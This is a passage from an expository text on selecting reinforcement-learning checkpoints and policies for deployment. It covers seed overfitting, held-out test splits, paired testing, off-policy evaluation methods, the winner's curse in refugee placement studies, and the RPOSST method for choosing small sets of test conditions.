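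Chang and colleagues also showed how selection can appear to work when it doesn't. They split the test questions in half at random, picked the most accurate checkpoint on one half, and compared it with the last checkpoint on both halves. The chosen checkpoint was 1.33 points better on the half used to choose it, but only 0.05 points better on the other half.

The last checkpoint is a riskier choice in reinforcement learning, where performance can collapse late in a run, as it often did for Echevarrieta and colleagues' simulated walker. *For SALE* describes a checkpointing rule designed to address this problem. During training, the program runs the current policy for up to 20 episodes and records its worst return. It replaces the saved checkpoint only if this return is higher than the saved checkpoint's worst return, and stops the assessment as soon as an episode scores below the saved value.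 After five million steps, the saved policy averaged 7,397 on Walker2d, compared with 6,519 for the latest policy from training without checkpoints. On the other four tasks, the differences were within the error. Using the mean of 20 episodes instead of the worst gave similar results. The rule also changed when training updates took place, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing a checkpoint, but it suggests that this choice can help when training is unstable and rarely matters otherwise.

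Another rule is to average scores over a window of neighboring checkpoints. If five neighbors each run 50 episodes, the average uses 250 episodes and has a standard error of about 2.5 points, compared with 5.7 for a single checkpoint. Rahn and colleagues argue that the returns around a policy represent its performance better than its own return does. That is a reason to try window averages, though they did not test them as a way of choosing what to deploy. A window's average can hide one very bad checkpoint, and the company will deploy only one checkpoint. So it should use the average to find a good stretch of training, look at the spread within it, and then test the checkpoint it wants to deploy.

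### Overfitting to tuning seeds

Tuning means trying many training settings and keeping the one that scores best. If every trial uses the same random seed, the chosen setting may just happen to suit that seed. Eimer and colleagues tested this by tuning on some seeds, then retraining with the chosen settings on ten others. One of their tasks was Acrobot, in which a motor must swing a two-link arm up to a target height. The score is roughly the number of steps this takes, so lower is better, and an attempt ends after 500 steps.

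DEHB, an automatic tuning tool, found settings that scored 71 on the one seed it used. On new seeds the same settings averaged 341, more than four times worse. Luck could explain this. If a training run either learns the task and scores about 80 or fails and scores 500, an average of 341 means that the settings work on nearly four seeds in ten. A tool that tries many settings on one seed would then easily find a run that succeeds.

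Using more tuning seeds should reduce the problem, and sometimes it did. Plain random search with three seeds found settings that scored 88 in tuning and 99 on new seeds. But the settings DEHB found with five seeds scored 79 in tuning and 465 on new seeds. By the same reasoning, those settings work on fewer than one seed in ten, so the chance of their working on all five tuning seeds would be a few in a million. Something besides luck probably differed between tuning and testing, so the DEHB result is weak evidence about how many seeds are enough.

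These figures describe what happens when someone trains again. If the company deploys the network from a lucky run, it keeps whatever that network learned and only needs to test it in new conditions. The danger is in treating the *settings* as proven, for example by retraining with them every month as the stock changes. Comparing settings takes many training runs. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a practitioner's book on language models, Verma (2026) calculates that if results vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 5 points, detecting a 5-point improvement takes about 16 runs per setting, and detecting a 2-point improvement takes nearly 100.

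### Dividing the test data in three

Because every choice uses up some of the data's independence, the company should divide its test conditions and seeds into three sets before training starts:

- The *tuning set* is for anything that shapes training: trying settings, fixing the reward, deciding when to stop.
- The *selection set* is for comparing the finished candidates.
- The *final test set* is for estimating how well the chosen policy performs. It is the held-out set, and the company uses it only after it has made its choice.

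Eimer and colleagues say such a division can cover variations of the environment, the seeds for its random events, the starting states, the seeds for training the agent, and the seeds of the tuning tool itself. Engineers easily overlook the decision about when to stop training. If a program saves a new "best" checkpoint whenever the score rises on 50 fixed starting states, those states are selection data, and the saved checkpoint's score on them is probably too high.

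Similar conditions should stay in the same set. Some of Chang and colleagues' validation items were rewordings of the same mathematics problem, so they assigned each original problem, with all its variants, to one side of the split. If the warehouse randomly divides its 1,000 combinations of item, shelf position, lighting and clutter, the same bottle will turn up in all three sets. That is acceptable if the robot will only ever handle these items, but if new stock will arrive, the final test should contain items that nobody used for training or choosing.

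There is no standard ratio, but reserving test data often makes the chosen policy only slightly worse. If the company sets aside 300 of its 1,000 episodes for the final test, the 20 candidates get 35 episodes each instead of 50. By the same formulas, the winner's true success rate falls from 82.6% to 82.3%. The company then gets an unbiased estimate of that rate, accurate to within about 4 points, instead of a score that is more than 9 points too high on average. Chang and colleagues' results also suggest that selection data have diminishing returns. Going from 32 validation questions to about 300 improved the chosen checkpoint's independent accuracy by only 0.32 points.

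The company should also write down its candidates, its scoring rule and its choice before it opens the final test set. Chang and colleagues did this in their commonsense runs, fixing the procedure before training and the chosen checkpoints before the independent test. If the company dislikes the final result and picks another policy, the final test set has become a second selection set, and the company needs a new test set.

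### How many test items, and why to use the same ones

Verma describes choosing checkpoints of a search agent with about 36 questions per dataset. One checkpoint scored 66.7% on a set of trivia questions but 55.6% on 500 questions, and some nearby checkpoints changed rank. For a success rate near 50%, Verma gives a 95% margin of error of 16.3 points with 36 questions, 9.8 with 100 and 4.4 with 500, and recommends using at least 500 to choose a checkpoint.

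Verma adds that 500 items are enough to detect a 5-point gap between two checkpoints, but this is too optimistic if the checkpoints are tested on different items. The 4.4-point margin applies to a single score. The margin for the difference between two independent scores is √2 times as large, or 6.2 points. To detect a 5-point gap reliably, the tester needs to use more items or test both checkpoints on the same ones.

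Using the same items is called *paired testing*. An item that is hard for both policies lowers both scores, so its difficulty largely cancels when the tester subtracts one from the other. For policies A and B whose results on single items have standard deviations σ_A and σ_B and correlation r, the variance of the average difference over n shared items is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar D)=\frac{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2r\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}{n}$$

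The higher the correlation, the smaller the error. With separate items r is zero and nothing cancels.

Suppose policies A and B are tested in the same warehouse conditions. In every 100 conditions, both succeed in 75, both fail in 12, only A succeeds in 8, and only B succeeds in 5. A's success rate is then 83% and B's is 80%, and only the 13 conditions where they disagree help to tell them apart. Detecting this difference takes about 1,100 shared conditions, compared with the 2,600 separate trials per policy calculated earlier for the same error rates. The next table shows the 95% margins for two policies that both succeed about half the time. Its last column assumes that they disagree on a fifth of the items.

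| Test items | One score | Difference, separate items | Difference, shared items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 16.3 | 23.1 | 14.6 |
| 100 | 9.8 | 13.9 | 8.8 |
| 500 | 4.4 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 4.4 | 2.8 |

In a simulator, a tester can give both policies the same random seed as well as the same starting state. This helps less once they act differently, because the same random numbers then affect different situations. Some noise also remains if the simulator isn't repeatable. Huang and colleagues' simulator isn't, so even two identical policies would get different results on some scenes.

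Fewer items can be enough when improvements are large. Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026), in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, chose their test size using a modified version of Lunar Lander in which two players share the controls of a spacecraft. They ran successive checkpoints of several agents on the same 100 seeds. Wherever the average return rose between checkpoints, they applied a paired significance test to 10 seeds, then 20, and so on. Fifty seeds were enough to distinguish the typical improvement from chance at the 5% level.

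The method is worth copying, but the figure of 50 seeds is specific to that game and the size of its improvements. It may also be too low. Simmons and colleagues examined only pairs of checkpoints in which the score had gone up, which happens about half the time even when the two are equally good. Among equally good pairs selected this way, a test with a nominal 5% false-alarm rate would wrongly report an improvement about 10% of the time. Their training program also compares many checkpoints on the same 50 seeds, so some will pass by luck.

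Game returns can also vary far more than yes-or-no results, so a tester should keep the result of every episode, not just the average. Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Play Again*, played 100 games with each of many trained Atari agents. For one training method on Q*bert, the average score of 2,425 was among the scores the agents were least likely to get, because their results fell into two clusters. Clary and colleagues note that playing more games with an existing agent takes much less computation than training another, and they list retesting the winner as one possible correction.

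More test items don't help if the test procedure changes between candidates. Verma evaluated the same checkpoint twice on 500 questions per dataset and got overall averages of 30.8% and 23.1%. Sampling error can hardly explain such a gap. The two evaluations differed in several ways, including the data file and the program that checked the answers, and Verma could not say which difference caused the gap. The company should run every candidate, including the last checkpoint and the incumbent, through the same version of the same test.

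## Narrowing the list with logged data

The warehouse company can't properly test 20 candidates on the robot, but it has records of thousands of picks by the incumbent policy. *Off-policy evaluation* uses such records to estimate how a different policy would have performed. *Beyond IPS* (2026) describes a similar problem in advertising, where companies choose among many policies for selecting ads but can put only a few into a live test.

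A log holds results only for the actions the incumbent took. If a candidate would have used a suction cup where the incumbent used a gripper, the log has no result for the suction cup, and the rest of the episode might have gone differently too. To estimate how the candidate would perform, a tester can either reweight the logged episodes or predict what would have happened under the candidate's actions.

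### Reweighting the episodes that happened

*Importance sampling* gives extra weight to logged episodes that the candidate would have been more likely to produce. If π₀ is the policy that made the log and h is everything that had happened in the episode before step t, the estimate from n episodes is

$$\hat J_{\text{IS}}(\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i R_i,\qquad w_i=\prod_{t}\frac{\pi(a_{i,t}\mid h_{i,t})}{\pi_0(a_{i,t}\mid h_{i,t})}$$

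Suppose the robot makes three choices per pick. The incumbent uses the suction cup 50% of the time, approaches from above 80% of the time and moves slowly 60% of the time. For a candidate, the figures are 80%, 60% and 90%. Using the suction cup then has a ratio of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and the other ratios follow in the same way. Here are four logged episodes:

| Logged choices | Ratios | Weight | Result |
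|---|---|---|---|
| suction, above, slow | 1.6 × 0.75 × 1.5 | 1.8 | success |
| gripper, above, slow | 0.4 × 0.75 × 1.5 | 0.45 | success |
| suction, side, fast | 1.6 × 2 × 0.25 | 0.8 | failure |
| gripper, above, fast | 0.4 × 0.75 × 0.25 | 0.075 | failure |

The incumbent succeeded in two of the four episodes. For the candidate, importance sampling gives an estimated success rate of (1.8 + 0.45)/4, or 56%. A common variant, *weighted importance sampling*, divides by the sum of the weights instead of by four, which gives 72%. Its estimate is slightly biased but usually varies much less from one log to another.

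The ordinary version is unbiased. If the incumbent produces an episode with probability b and the candidate produces it with probability e, the weight is e/b, so on average the episode contributes b × e/b = e, its correct share. For this to hold, the company must know the true value of b, b must be above zero for every episode the candidate might produce, and the candidate must not have been trained on the same episodes. An incumbent that always acts the same way in the same situation fails the second condition for any candidate that acts differently.

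Weighting the episodes increases the variance of the estimate. A log of n episodes is worth roughly n divided by the average squared weight, called the *effective sample size*. In the three-choice example the average squared weight is 2.34, so 1,000 logged episodes give the company about as much information as 430 episodes run with the candidate itself. If an episode had 50 choices, and the two policies differed as much on each, it would take about 1.4 million logged episodes to match one run with the candidate. *The Replay Gap* (2026) points out this collapse in effective sample size for language-model agents that work in 50-step episodes. When a stronger model took over early in a task, its actions departed from the logged ones almost at once.

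### How an unbiased estimate picks the worse policy

Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill (2017), in *Importance Sampling for Fair Policy Selection*, call a selection method fair if it is at least as likely to pick the best candidate as to pick any other. With two candidates, a fair method only has to pick the better one at least half the time, and they showed that importance sampling can fail to do even that.

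In the first example, an agent moves along a row of ten positions. Moving right earns nothing until the last position, where every further move right earns 10. Moving left earns 1 and returns the agent to the start. The logging policy moved left or right at random for 200 steps per episode. One candidate policy goes left 99% of the time and earns about 200 per episode, while the other goes right 99% of the time and earns about 1,700. With 1,000 logged episodes, importance sampling still gave the left-going policy the higher estimate about 60% of the time, and weighted importance sampling did so about 95% of the time.

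Both candidates differ from the logging policy by the same amount, so their weights follow the same distribution. But the right-going candidate earns its reward in long runs of right moves, which a random policy rarely makes. Its estimate is therefore far too low in most logs and enormously too high in a very few. The estimate is correct on average, but the company has only one log. The short-sighted candidate collects small rewards that turn up in every episode, so its estimate is less affected. A person reading the log could see that nine moves to the right lead to a position worth 10 a step, but importance sampling can't use that pattern because it weights each episode as a whole.

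In the second example, half of the episodes last two steps and half last 80. Action X earns 1 per step in the short episodes, and action Y earns 1 per step in the long ones. A policy that nearly always picks Y is worth about 40, and one that nearly always picks X is worth about 1.4, but the median estimates were 0.01 for the Y policy and 0.98 for the X policy. In a typical 80-step episode from a random logging policy, about 40 actions disagree with the candidate and the product of the ratios is around 10⁻⁵⁶, so the long episodes contribute almost nothing to the estimate. Doroudi and colleagues worry about this for teaching programs and chatbots, where a bad policy may make people leave early, producing short episodes. They suggest comparing each episode only with others of the same length and then combining the results across lengths. This fixed the example above, but in another example,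 where the policy affected episode length, it still sometimes failed when the candidates were close.

They also give a condition that guarantees a fair choice, and an algorithm that returns "No Fair Comparison" if the log doesn't meet it. The condition requires about 35,000 logged episodes for two candidates whose true success rates are 3 points apart, if the largest possible weight is 4.8, as in the three-choice example. The bound is loose, so a much smaller log may be enough in practice, but the option of returning no answer is worth copying.

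### Predicting the episodes that didn't happen

*Fitted Q-evaluation* (FQE) avoids the long product of ratios by working one step at a time. It estimates a function Q(s, a), the return the candidate would collect from now on if the robot took action a in situation s and the candidate made every choice after that. The program starts with an arbitrary guess. For each logged step, which led from s to s′ and earned reward r, it adds r to the current guess of what the candidate would earn from s′. It then fits a new function to these totals and repeats:

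$$Q_{k+1}=\arg\min_{f}\sum_{(s,a,r,s')}\bigl(f(s,a)-r-Q_k(s',\pi)\bigr)^2$$

Here Q(s′, π) is the average of Q over the actions the candidate might choose in s′. The final estimate is the average of Q(s, π) over the starting situations. FQE can join the beginning of one logged episode to the end of another if both passed through similar situations, so in the row of ten positions it could learn from scattered moves that going right leads to reward.

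Fitted Q-evaluation needs data on the situations and actions that each candidate would reach, and a suitable family of functions to fit. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, show that the repeated fitting can diverge even with infinite data, perfect optimization and a simple family that contains the correct Q. The usual extra assumption is *Bellman completeness*, which means that an exact round of fitting that starts from any function in the family must produce another function in the family. Kallus (2025), in *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting*, traces the instability to the fitting step, which weights errors by how often the logging policy visited a situation rather than how often the candidate would. Reweighting the data by the ratio of these two frequencies removes the need for completeness but requires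 an estimate of that ratio.

A third approach is to learn a model of the environment from the log and run the candidate inside it. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) applies this to language-model agents, using logs from an unknown mixture of other models. The approach doesn't use ratios, so it doesn't require the logging policy's probabilities. But the estimate's accuracy depends on how well the model predicts the results of the candidate's actions, and if the incumbent rarely took those actions, the log contains little relevant training data.

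All these methods do worst on the candidates that differ most from the incumbent. With importance sampling, the tester can at least spot the problem from a low effective sample size. FQE and learned models return a precise-looking number even for these candidates.

### Is choosing easier than estimating?

Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) proved in *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* that, in the worst case, picking the best candidate from logged data is no easier than estimating every candidate's success rate.

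Their proof turns any reliable selector into an evaluator. To estimate a policy's return, they add a decision at the start of the task between stopping for a fixed reward r and continuing with the policy. The selector chooses between these two options. If it picks the policy, they raise r, and if it picks the fixed reward, they lower r. Each choice halves the range in which the policy's return can lie, so seven choices determine a success rate to within a percentage point. Selection therefore can't need much less data than evaluation, which is known to require, in the worst case, a number of episodes that grows like A^(H−1), where A is the number of actions and H the number of steps. With two actions and 50 steps, A^(H−1) is more than 10¹⁴.

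The result applies only to the worst case. If all the candidates are equally good, for instance, any choice is fine, however hard their returns are to estimate. If evaluation works for every candidate, selection also works and needs hardly any more data. The theorem rules out only a selector that works everywhere without assumptions about the logs, the task or the candidates.

An alternative that relies on different assumptions is to compare the candidates' value functions. Many training methods produce a value function, which predicts the return from each action, along with the policy. In an optimal value function, the prediction for each step equals the reward plus the prediction for the best next action, averaged over what might happen next. The *Bellman error* is the average squared violation of this rule, and a tester can choose the candidate with the smallest one. This method needs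 logs that cover an optimal policy as well as all the candidates, and at least one candidate whose value function is nearly optimal. Otherwise it can make a very poor choice. For example, a value function exactly 100 times the optimal one ranks all actions correctly and gives an optimal policy, but its Bellman error is huge.

When the assumptions hold, selection by Bellman error can need less data than FQE, especially if the environment has no randomness. It is also easier to set up. Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues train a second network to predict the Bellman error, so that random outcomes don't count as errors. Because this is an ordinary prediction task with fixed targets, they can use held-out data to choose the network's size. In two simple control tasks and noisy versions of them, their method often beat FQE when the log was small. FQE typically failed by greatly overestimating one candidate,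 while the Bellman method sometimes selected a value function that had low Bellman error but was not close to optimal. Using FQE to pick ten candidates and Bellman error to choose among them gave more consistent results than either method alone.

On two Atari games, FQE, Bellman error and the combination all failed to beat a random pick consistently. The researchers took a million logged steps per game from a public dataset, trained candidates on half of them and used the other half to choose. They measured regret as a share of the gap between the best and worst candidates. In a separate check on 90 policies, the rank correlation between FQE's estimates and true performance was 0.12 for Seaquest and 0.02 for Breakout, where 1 would be a perfect ranking and 0 no relation. The logs weren't designed to be difficult, but nobody had made sure that they covered what the candidates would do, which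 is probably also true of most companies' logs.

### Tuning the evaluator and splitting the logs

FQE and learned models have settings of their own, such as the size of the network, and different settings can rank the candidates differently. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*, ask how to choose among several evaluators of the same policy. Their method, LSTD-Tournament, gives each evaluator's function Qᵢ the loss

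$$\max_{k}\;\Bigl|\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[Q_k(s,a)\,\bigl(Q_i(s,a)-r-\gamma\,Q_i(s',\pi)\bigr)\bigr]\Bigr|$$

and keeps the one with the smallest. The inner bracket is the amount by which Qᵢ disagrees with one logged step, and γ is a discount on later rewards. For the correct function, these disagreements average zero, and they still do if the tester weights them by any function of the situation and action. The method uses the rival functions as the weights. Since it averages the disagreements without squaring them, chance events in the environment cancel out. The theory assumes that one of the functions is correct and that the log covers the policy well enough.

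Testing such methods requires evaluators of known quality, which are hard to get from FQE because it is unstable. The researchers instead built 15 versions of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with different gravity, and another 15 with different amounts of noise. They treated one version as the real world, generated a log of 3,200 steps in it, and had each selector pick the version that best predicted the returns of a set of policies. They calculated the Q values without any training, by running the policy 128 times from each logged point. LSTD-Tournament was the most reliable selector, though some other methods beat it in particular settings but failed badly when the true environment changed. Most methods got worse as the share of data from the evaluated policy fell, and all of them got worse as the available versions moved further from the true one. These results are preliminary and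 come from one simulated robot, and the method only picks an evaluator, which the tester must then use on the candidates. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead tunes the training method itself from logs alone, and its results matched or beat selection by off-policy evaluation.

Small logs add a further problem if the company also trains its candidates on them. It has to train on one part of the log and evaluate on the other, and if only a few logged episodes went well, one part may contain none of them. *Data-Efficient Pipeline for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Limited Data* (Nie, Flet-Berliac and colleagues, 2022) proposes splitting the log in half at random several times. For each split, the pipeline trains a policy on one half with each combination of training method and settings, then evaluates that policy on the other half. It averages each combination's estimates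 across the splits, picks the combination with the best average and retrains with it on the whole log.

In a simulation of treating 1,000 sepsis patients, with up to 540 combinations to choose from, five random splits led to a policy with an average return of 6.75. The best available policy had a return of 7.86, and ordinary two-fold cross-validation, which splits the data once and uses each half in turn, reached only 0.74. The advantage of using five splits shrank with 5,000 patients. On a robot task with 200 human demonstrations, the success rate was 70% with five splits and 42% with two-fold cross-validation, while the best available policy reached 74%. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure gives no accurate estimate of the final policy's performance, because the retraining uses all the data. Averaging over splits also reduces only the error that comes from how the data happened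 to be split, and doesn't correct a mistake the evaluator makes on every split.

### Gains that did not exist

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, February 2026) shows how large such a repeated mistake can be, using the placement of refugees in US cities. Resettlement agencies want as many refugees as possible to have a job after 90 days. Each placement is a single decision, so there is no long product of ratios. Two groups of researchers had proposed choosing cities with a model trained on past placements, and they reported employment gains of 22% to 75%. But both groups had calculated those gains from the model's own predictions of what would have happened in other cities.

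Bastani and colleagues built a simulation with 43 locations and refugees whose characteristics matched published statistics. A person's chance of finding work was the average of two numbers, one for the person and one for the location. Because every location was full, moving one refugee to a better location meant moving another out of it. The two changes cancelled exactly, so no placement policy could raise expected employment.

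They trained a model on 33,000 simulated refugees, then used it both to place 1,000 new ones and to predict how much employment would rise. With the kind of model and evaluation that one of the original groups had used, the predicted rise was around 60%. Two other kinds of model predicted smaller gains than that one, though in other versions of the simulation they predicted larger ones. Retraining the evaluating model on random resamples of the data, which one group had offered as a check, reduced the false gain for some models but not for all. Importance sampling, usually called *inverse probability weighting* (IPW) when applied to single decisions, was right on average. But with 43 locations, only a few refugees had gone where the new policy would send them, so its estimates varied too much to be useful.

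The practice is common. The researchers found 55 papers published in *Management Science* from 2015 to 2024 that estimated a model from data, used it to optimize a decision and reported the improvement. Of these, 53 calculated the improvement from a model's predictions, and 35 used the same model that had chosen the decisions.

Reusing a model in this way invites the ordinary winner's curse, since the policy picks whatever the model happens to overrate. The usual cure is to evaluate with a second model trained on separate data. If the errors are random noise, the second model won't repeat them. But a model can also have systematic errors, and then a second model trained in the same way has them too. If Q* is the true expected outcome and Q̂ the evaluating model, the expected estimate is

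$$\mathbb{E}[\hat J_{\text{model}}(\hat\pi)]=J(\hat\pi)+\mathbb{E}\bigl[\hat Q(x,\hat\pi(x))-Q^*(x,\hat\pi(x))\bigr]$$

The last term is the model's average error on the actions the new policy chooses. Splitting the data makes the policy independent of the evaluating model's noise, but it doesn't remove errors that both models share, and the policy tends to choose the actions that those errors make look better than they are.

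In the first of Bastani and colleagues' two examples, the model has the wrong shape. In a warehouse version of this example, a firmer grip works steadily better up to 99% of full force. Beyond that, the robot starts to crush the item, and at full force it destroys every item. A straight line fitted to evenly spread data is accurate nearly everywhere, with a typical error of about 6% of the best possible result. But it predicts that full force is best and will give 99.5% of the best possible result, when the true figure is zero. A second dataset, however large, would not correct this error because it would give the same line.

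In the second example, the model has the correct form but too little data on one of the options. Nearly all past refugees went to city B rather than city A. Employment depends on a personal characteristic x and not on the city, but the data from B can't show whether x helps everywhere or only in B. Most modern methods penalize large coefficients to keep estimates stable (*regularization*), and the penalty is smallest if the model splits the effect of x evenly between the two explanations. The model then predicts that x matters only half as much in A, so that people with low x will do better there. A policy based on this model sends them to A, but the predicted gain doesn't exist. A second model with the same penalty splits the effect in the same way, and both would pass the standard checks for accuracy and stability, because those checks use data that come almost entirely from B.

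The 60% figure includes both this surviving bias and some ordinary noise that separate data would have removed, because it comes from runs in which one model both chose and evaluated the placements. The two examples, rather than this figure, show that splitting the data isn't a general cure. The simulation's creators acknowledge that it did not show the real placement policies to be useless.

They had sent their criticism privately to both groups, and one replied with new estimates. In *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026) applied IPW to real placements of refugees whom a US agency had assigned in a way unrelated to their job prospects. They also used *augmented* IPW (AIPW), which starts from the model's predictions and corrects them with the outcomes of people who happened to go where the policy would have sent them.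 If the placement probabilities are right, the correction removes the model's bias. For the main analysis of each dataset, the table shows gains in percentage points, with 95% intervals, over employment rates of about 34%.

| Method | Original data | Newer data |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own predictions | 13.2 | 8.4 |
| IPW | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) |
| AIPW | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) |
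| AIPW, local variant | 10.8 (1.1 to 20.6) | 8.6 (2.4 to 14.8) |

Bansak and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse did not produce the original results. They suggest that their models may understate the gains by shrinking differences between cities too strongly. Every estimate in their ten analyses was positive and most intervals excluded zero, so some real benefit is likely, but its size is much less certain. The IPW estimates ranged from 1.6 to 20.7 points depending on the data and the details of the method, and an interval from −0.4 to 28.8 is too wide to confirm a gain of 13. Bastani and colleagues had called this the "medium data" regime, where there is enough data to train a convincing model but not enough to check it without relying on a model. In an earlier paper, *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025), the same three researchers proposed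 training policies partly to make their gains easier to confirm with IPW.

### When logs can rank and when they should only remove

Logs can rank candidates when episodes involve few decisions, the incumbent chose among its options with known probabilities, and the effective sample size is large enough to detect the differences that matter. The three-choice robot would meet these conditions. With 20,000 logged picks, the effective sample size for the example candidate is about 8,500, which gives a standard error of roughly 0.4 points, small enough to separate policies 3 points apart. The log also has an advantage over a designed test because each condition appears in it as often as it did in real use. The winner's curse still inflates the top candidate's estimate somewhat.

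A robot that chooses a motor command many times a second doesn't qualify, and neither does a language-model agent with 50 steps per task. For these, the company should use FQE or a learned model, and only to remove candidates. The earlier formulas for the warehouse show why removing candidates is safer than picking a winner. Suppose the log holds no information, as on Atari. If the company deploys the candidate with the highest estimate, it gets an average policy, with a true success rate of 80%. If it drops the lower half of the list and tests each of the remaining ten for 100 real episodes instead of 50, the winner has a true rate of about 82.8%, no worse than the 82.6% from testing all 20, and any information in the log would improve on that.

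That calculation assumes that a bad ranking is random. It may be worse than random, as in the examples of short-sighted policies and short episodes, and then halving the list could systematically remove the best candidates. So a low estimate should count against a candidate only if the log contains plenty of examples of what that candidate would do. If a candidate's effective sample size is tiny, the log has too little data to judge it, and the candidate should go on to the next stage unranked. The company can also test the evaluator on earlier policies whose real success rates it already knows. If the evaluator can't put those in roughly the right order, there is little reason to trust it with new ones.

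A company can collect its next log in a way that makes other policies easier to evaluate later, a problem Douglas and Persson (2026) study in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*. Concentrating on actions that earn high rewards reduces the variance of the estimates, but it may leave out actions that a future candidate would take. For the warehouse, this would mean letting the incumbent occasionally choose a different tool or approach where a mistake would do little harm, and recording the probability of each choice. Where some live trials are possible, the company can also combine them with the log, as *Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning under Interaction Budgets* (2026) does for policies trained on logged data.

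## Choosing a small set of test conditions

Candidates that pass the check against the logs still have to be run in some of the warehouse pool's 1,000 conditions. Five episodes in each of ten random conditions give a standard error of 8 points, as calculated earlier, compared with 5.7 for one episode in each of 50. If the company could find ten conditions whose average matched the pool's for every candidate, the only error left would come from random variation between episodes in the same condition, and the standard error would be 4.9 points. Matching that accuracy with one episode per random condition would take 67 episodes, so the ten well-chosen conditions would save setting up 57 conditions but only 17 episodes.

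Morrill and colleagues built RPOSST (robust population optimization for a small set of test cases) to choose a small set of test conditions. It is the most developed method of this kind designed for reinforcement-learning policies.

### The table of results

RPOSST starts from a few existing policies, called *tuning policies*. The tester runs each of them in every condition of the pool and records the average results in a table M, where M_cj is the result of policy j in condition c. The program then looks for a small set S of conditions, and a weight u_c for each, that together reproduce the result of the full test. If w_c are the weights in the full test, such as the deployment distribution, the error for policy j is

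$$\Bigl|\sum_{c\in S}u_c M_{cj}-\sum_{c}w_c M_{cj}\Bigr|$$

Here is a made-up table with four conditions and three tuning policies, in percent:

| Condition | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 95 | 95 | 90 |
| Bags | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| Bottles | 60 | 90 | 30 |
| Clutter | 65 | 55 | 20 |
| Average | 75 | 70 | 50 |

Suppose the company can test only two of the four conditions, and all four matter equally. With equal weights, boxes and bags give policy C a score of 75%, which is 25 points too high because C mostly fails on bottles and clutter. Boxes and clutter give the three policies scores of 80%, 75% and 55%, each 5 points too high. Weighting boxes at 40% and clutter at 60% changes these scores to 77%, 71% and 48%, which reduces the largest error to 2 points. No other pair has a largest error below 5 points under any weights.

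### A game against an adversary

After the company settles on its short test, the policies it will be used on and the importance of each condition may change. RPOSST prepares for both changes by treating building the test as a game. The tester lists the weightings that might apply in future. In each round, the test-builder proposes conditions and weights, and the program draws N pairs, each with a tuning policy and a weighting. An adversary keeps the k pairs for which the short test is most wrong, and the builder's loss is the average error over those k pairs.

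This criterion is called *k-of-N robustness*. If k equals N, the builder minimizes the average error. If k is 1 and N is 100, the builder focuses on something close to the worst case. As N grows with k/N fixed, the criterion becomes the average error over the worst k/N of all pairs, a measure known in finance as *conditional value at risk*. With a finite list of pairs, the program can calculate this average exactly, without random draws. Morrill and colleagues set the fraction to 1%. Their largest experiment had about 150 pairs, so the adversary could use the worst pair and about half of the next one.

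In the warehouse table, suppose bags might come to make up 40% of the work and the other three conditions 20% each. Policy B's true average would then be 64%, but its score on the short test would still be 71%. An adversary that can choose either weighting picks policy B and the new weighting, which give an error of 7 points. The builder's best response is to lower the weight on boxes to about 37%. This reduces the largest error across both weightings to 5.9 points, but raises the largest error under the original weighting from 2 points to 3.9.

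The program finds the weights with an algorithm called *regret matching+*. "Regret" here means how much better the builder would have done by putting all the weight on one condition, not the loss from deploying the wrong policy. After the adversary picks policy j, let x_c be M_cj if the short test's score was too low and −M_cj if it was too high. The program keeps a running total q_c for each condition, starting at zero, and updates it and the weights by

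$$q_c\leftarrow\max\Bigl(0,\;q_c+x_c-\sum_i u_i x_i\Bigr),\qquad u_c=\frac{q_c}{\sum_i q_i}$$

Take boxes and clutter again, with the original weighting and an adversary that picks the single worst policy. With equal weights, all three scores are 5 points too high, so let the adversary pick C. Then x is −90 for boxes and −20 for clutter, with a weighted average of −55. The totals become 0 and 35, and clutter gets all the weight. C's score falls to 20%, which is 30 points too low, so x is now +90 and +20, the totals become 70 and 35, and boxes get two thirds of the weight. The next rounds follow in the same way:

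| Round | Weight on boxes | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5.0 |
| 2 | 0% | 30.0 |
| 3 | 67% | 16.7 |
| 4 | 36% | 4.5 |
| 5 | 62% | 13.3 |
| 6 | 39% | 2.5 |

The weights swing above and below the best value, 40%, and get closer to it. The program keeps the best round, and Morrill and colleagues prove that after T rounds with m conditions, that round's loss exceeds the lowest possible by at most a multiple of √(m/T). The program repeats this process for every possible set of m conditions and returns the set with the smallest loss. If the errors come from random draws, it makes this final comparison using a procedure called successive rejects. Another version of RPOSST picks new conditions at random for each test, so two candidates may face different conditions, and then their scores aren't comparable.

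Trying every set is practical only for small tests. A pool of 46 conditions forms 1,035 pairs, and 500 rounds took about 90 seconds on one computer. The warehouse's 1,000 conditions form 166 million sets of three, so the program would have to add conditions one at a time, which may give a less accurate test.

### Results in races and poker

Morrill and colleagues tested RPOSST on Racing Arrows, poker and Gran Turismo 7. In all three games, each test condition is an opponent. They invented Racing Arrows, the simplest of the three, to imitate overtaking. A faster follower and a slower leader each secretly choose an angle. The leader wins if the two angles are close enough to block the follower. Otherwise, the car that travels farther wins. The poker data came from annual competitions between programs, with 12 entrants in 2012 and 15 in 2017. For Gran Turismo 7, the researchers took 43 checkpoints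 from a single training run and added three drivers built into the game. They had all 46 race one another, 20 times per pairing.

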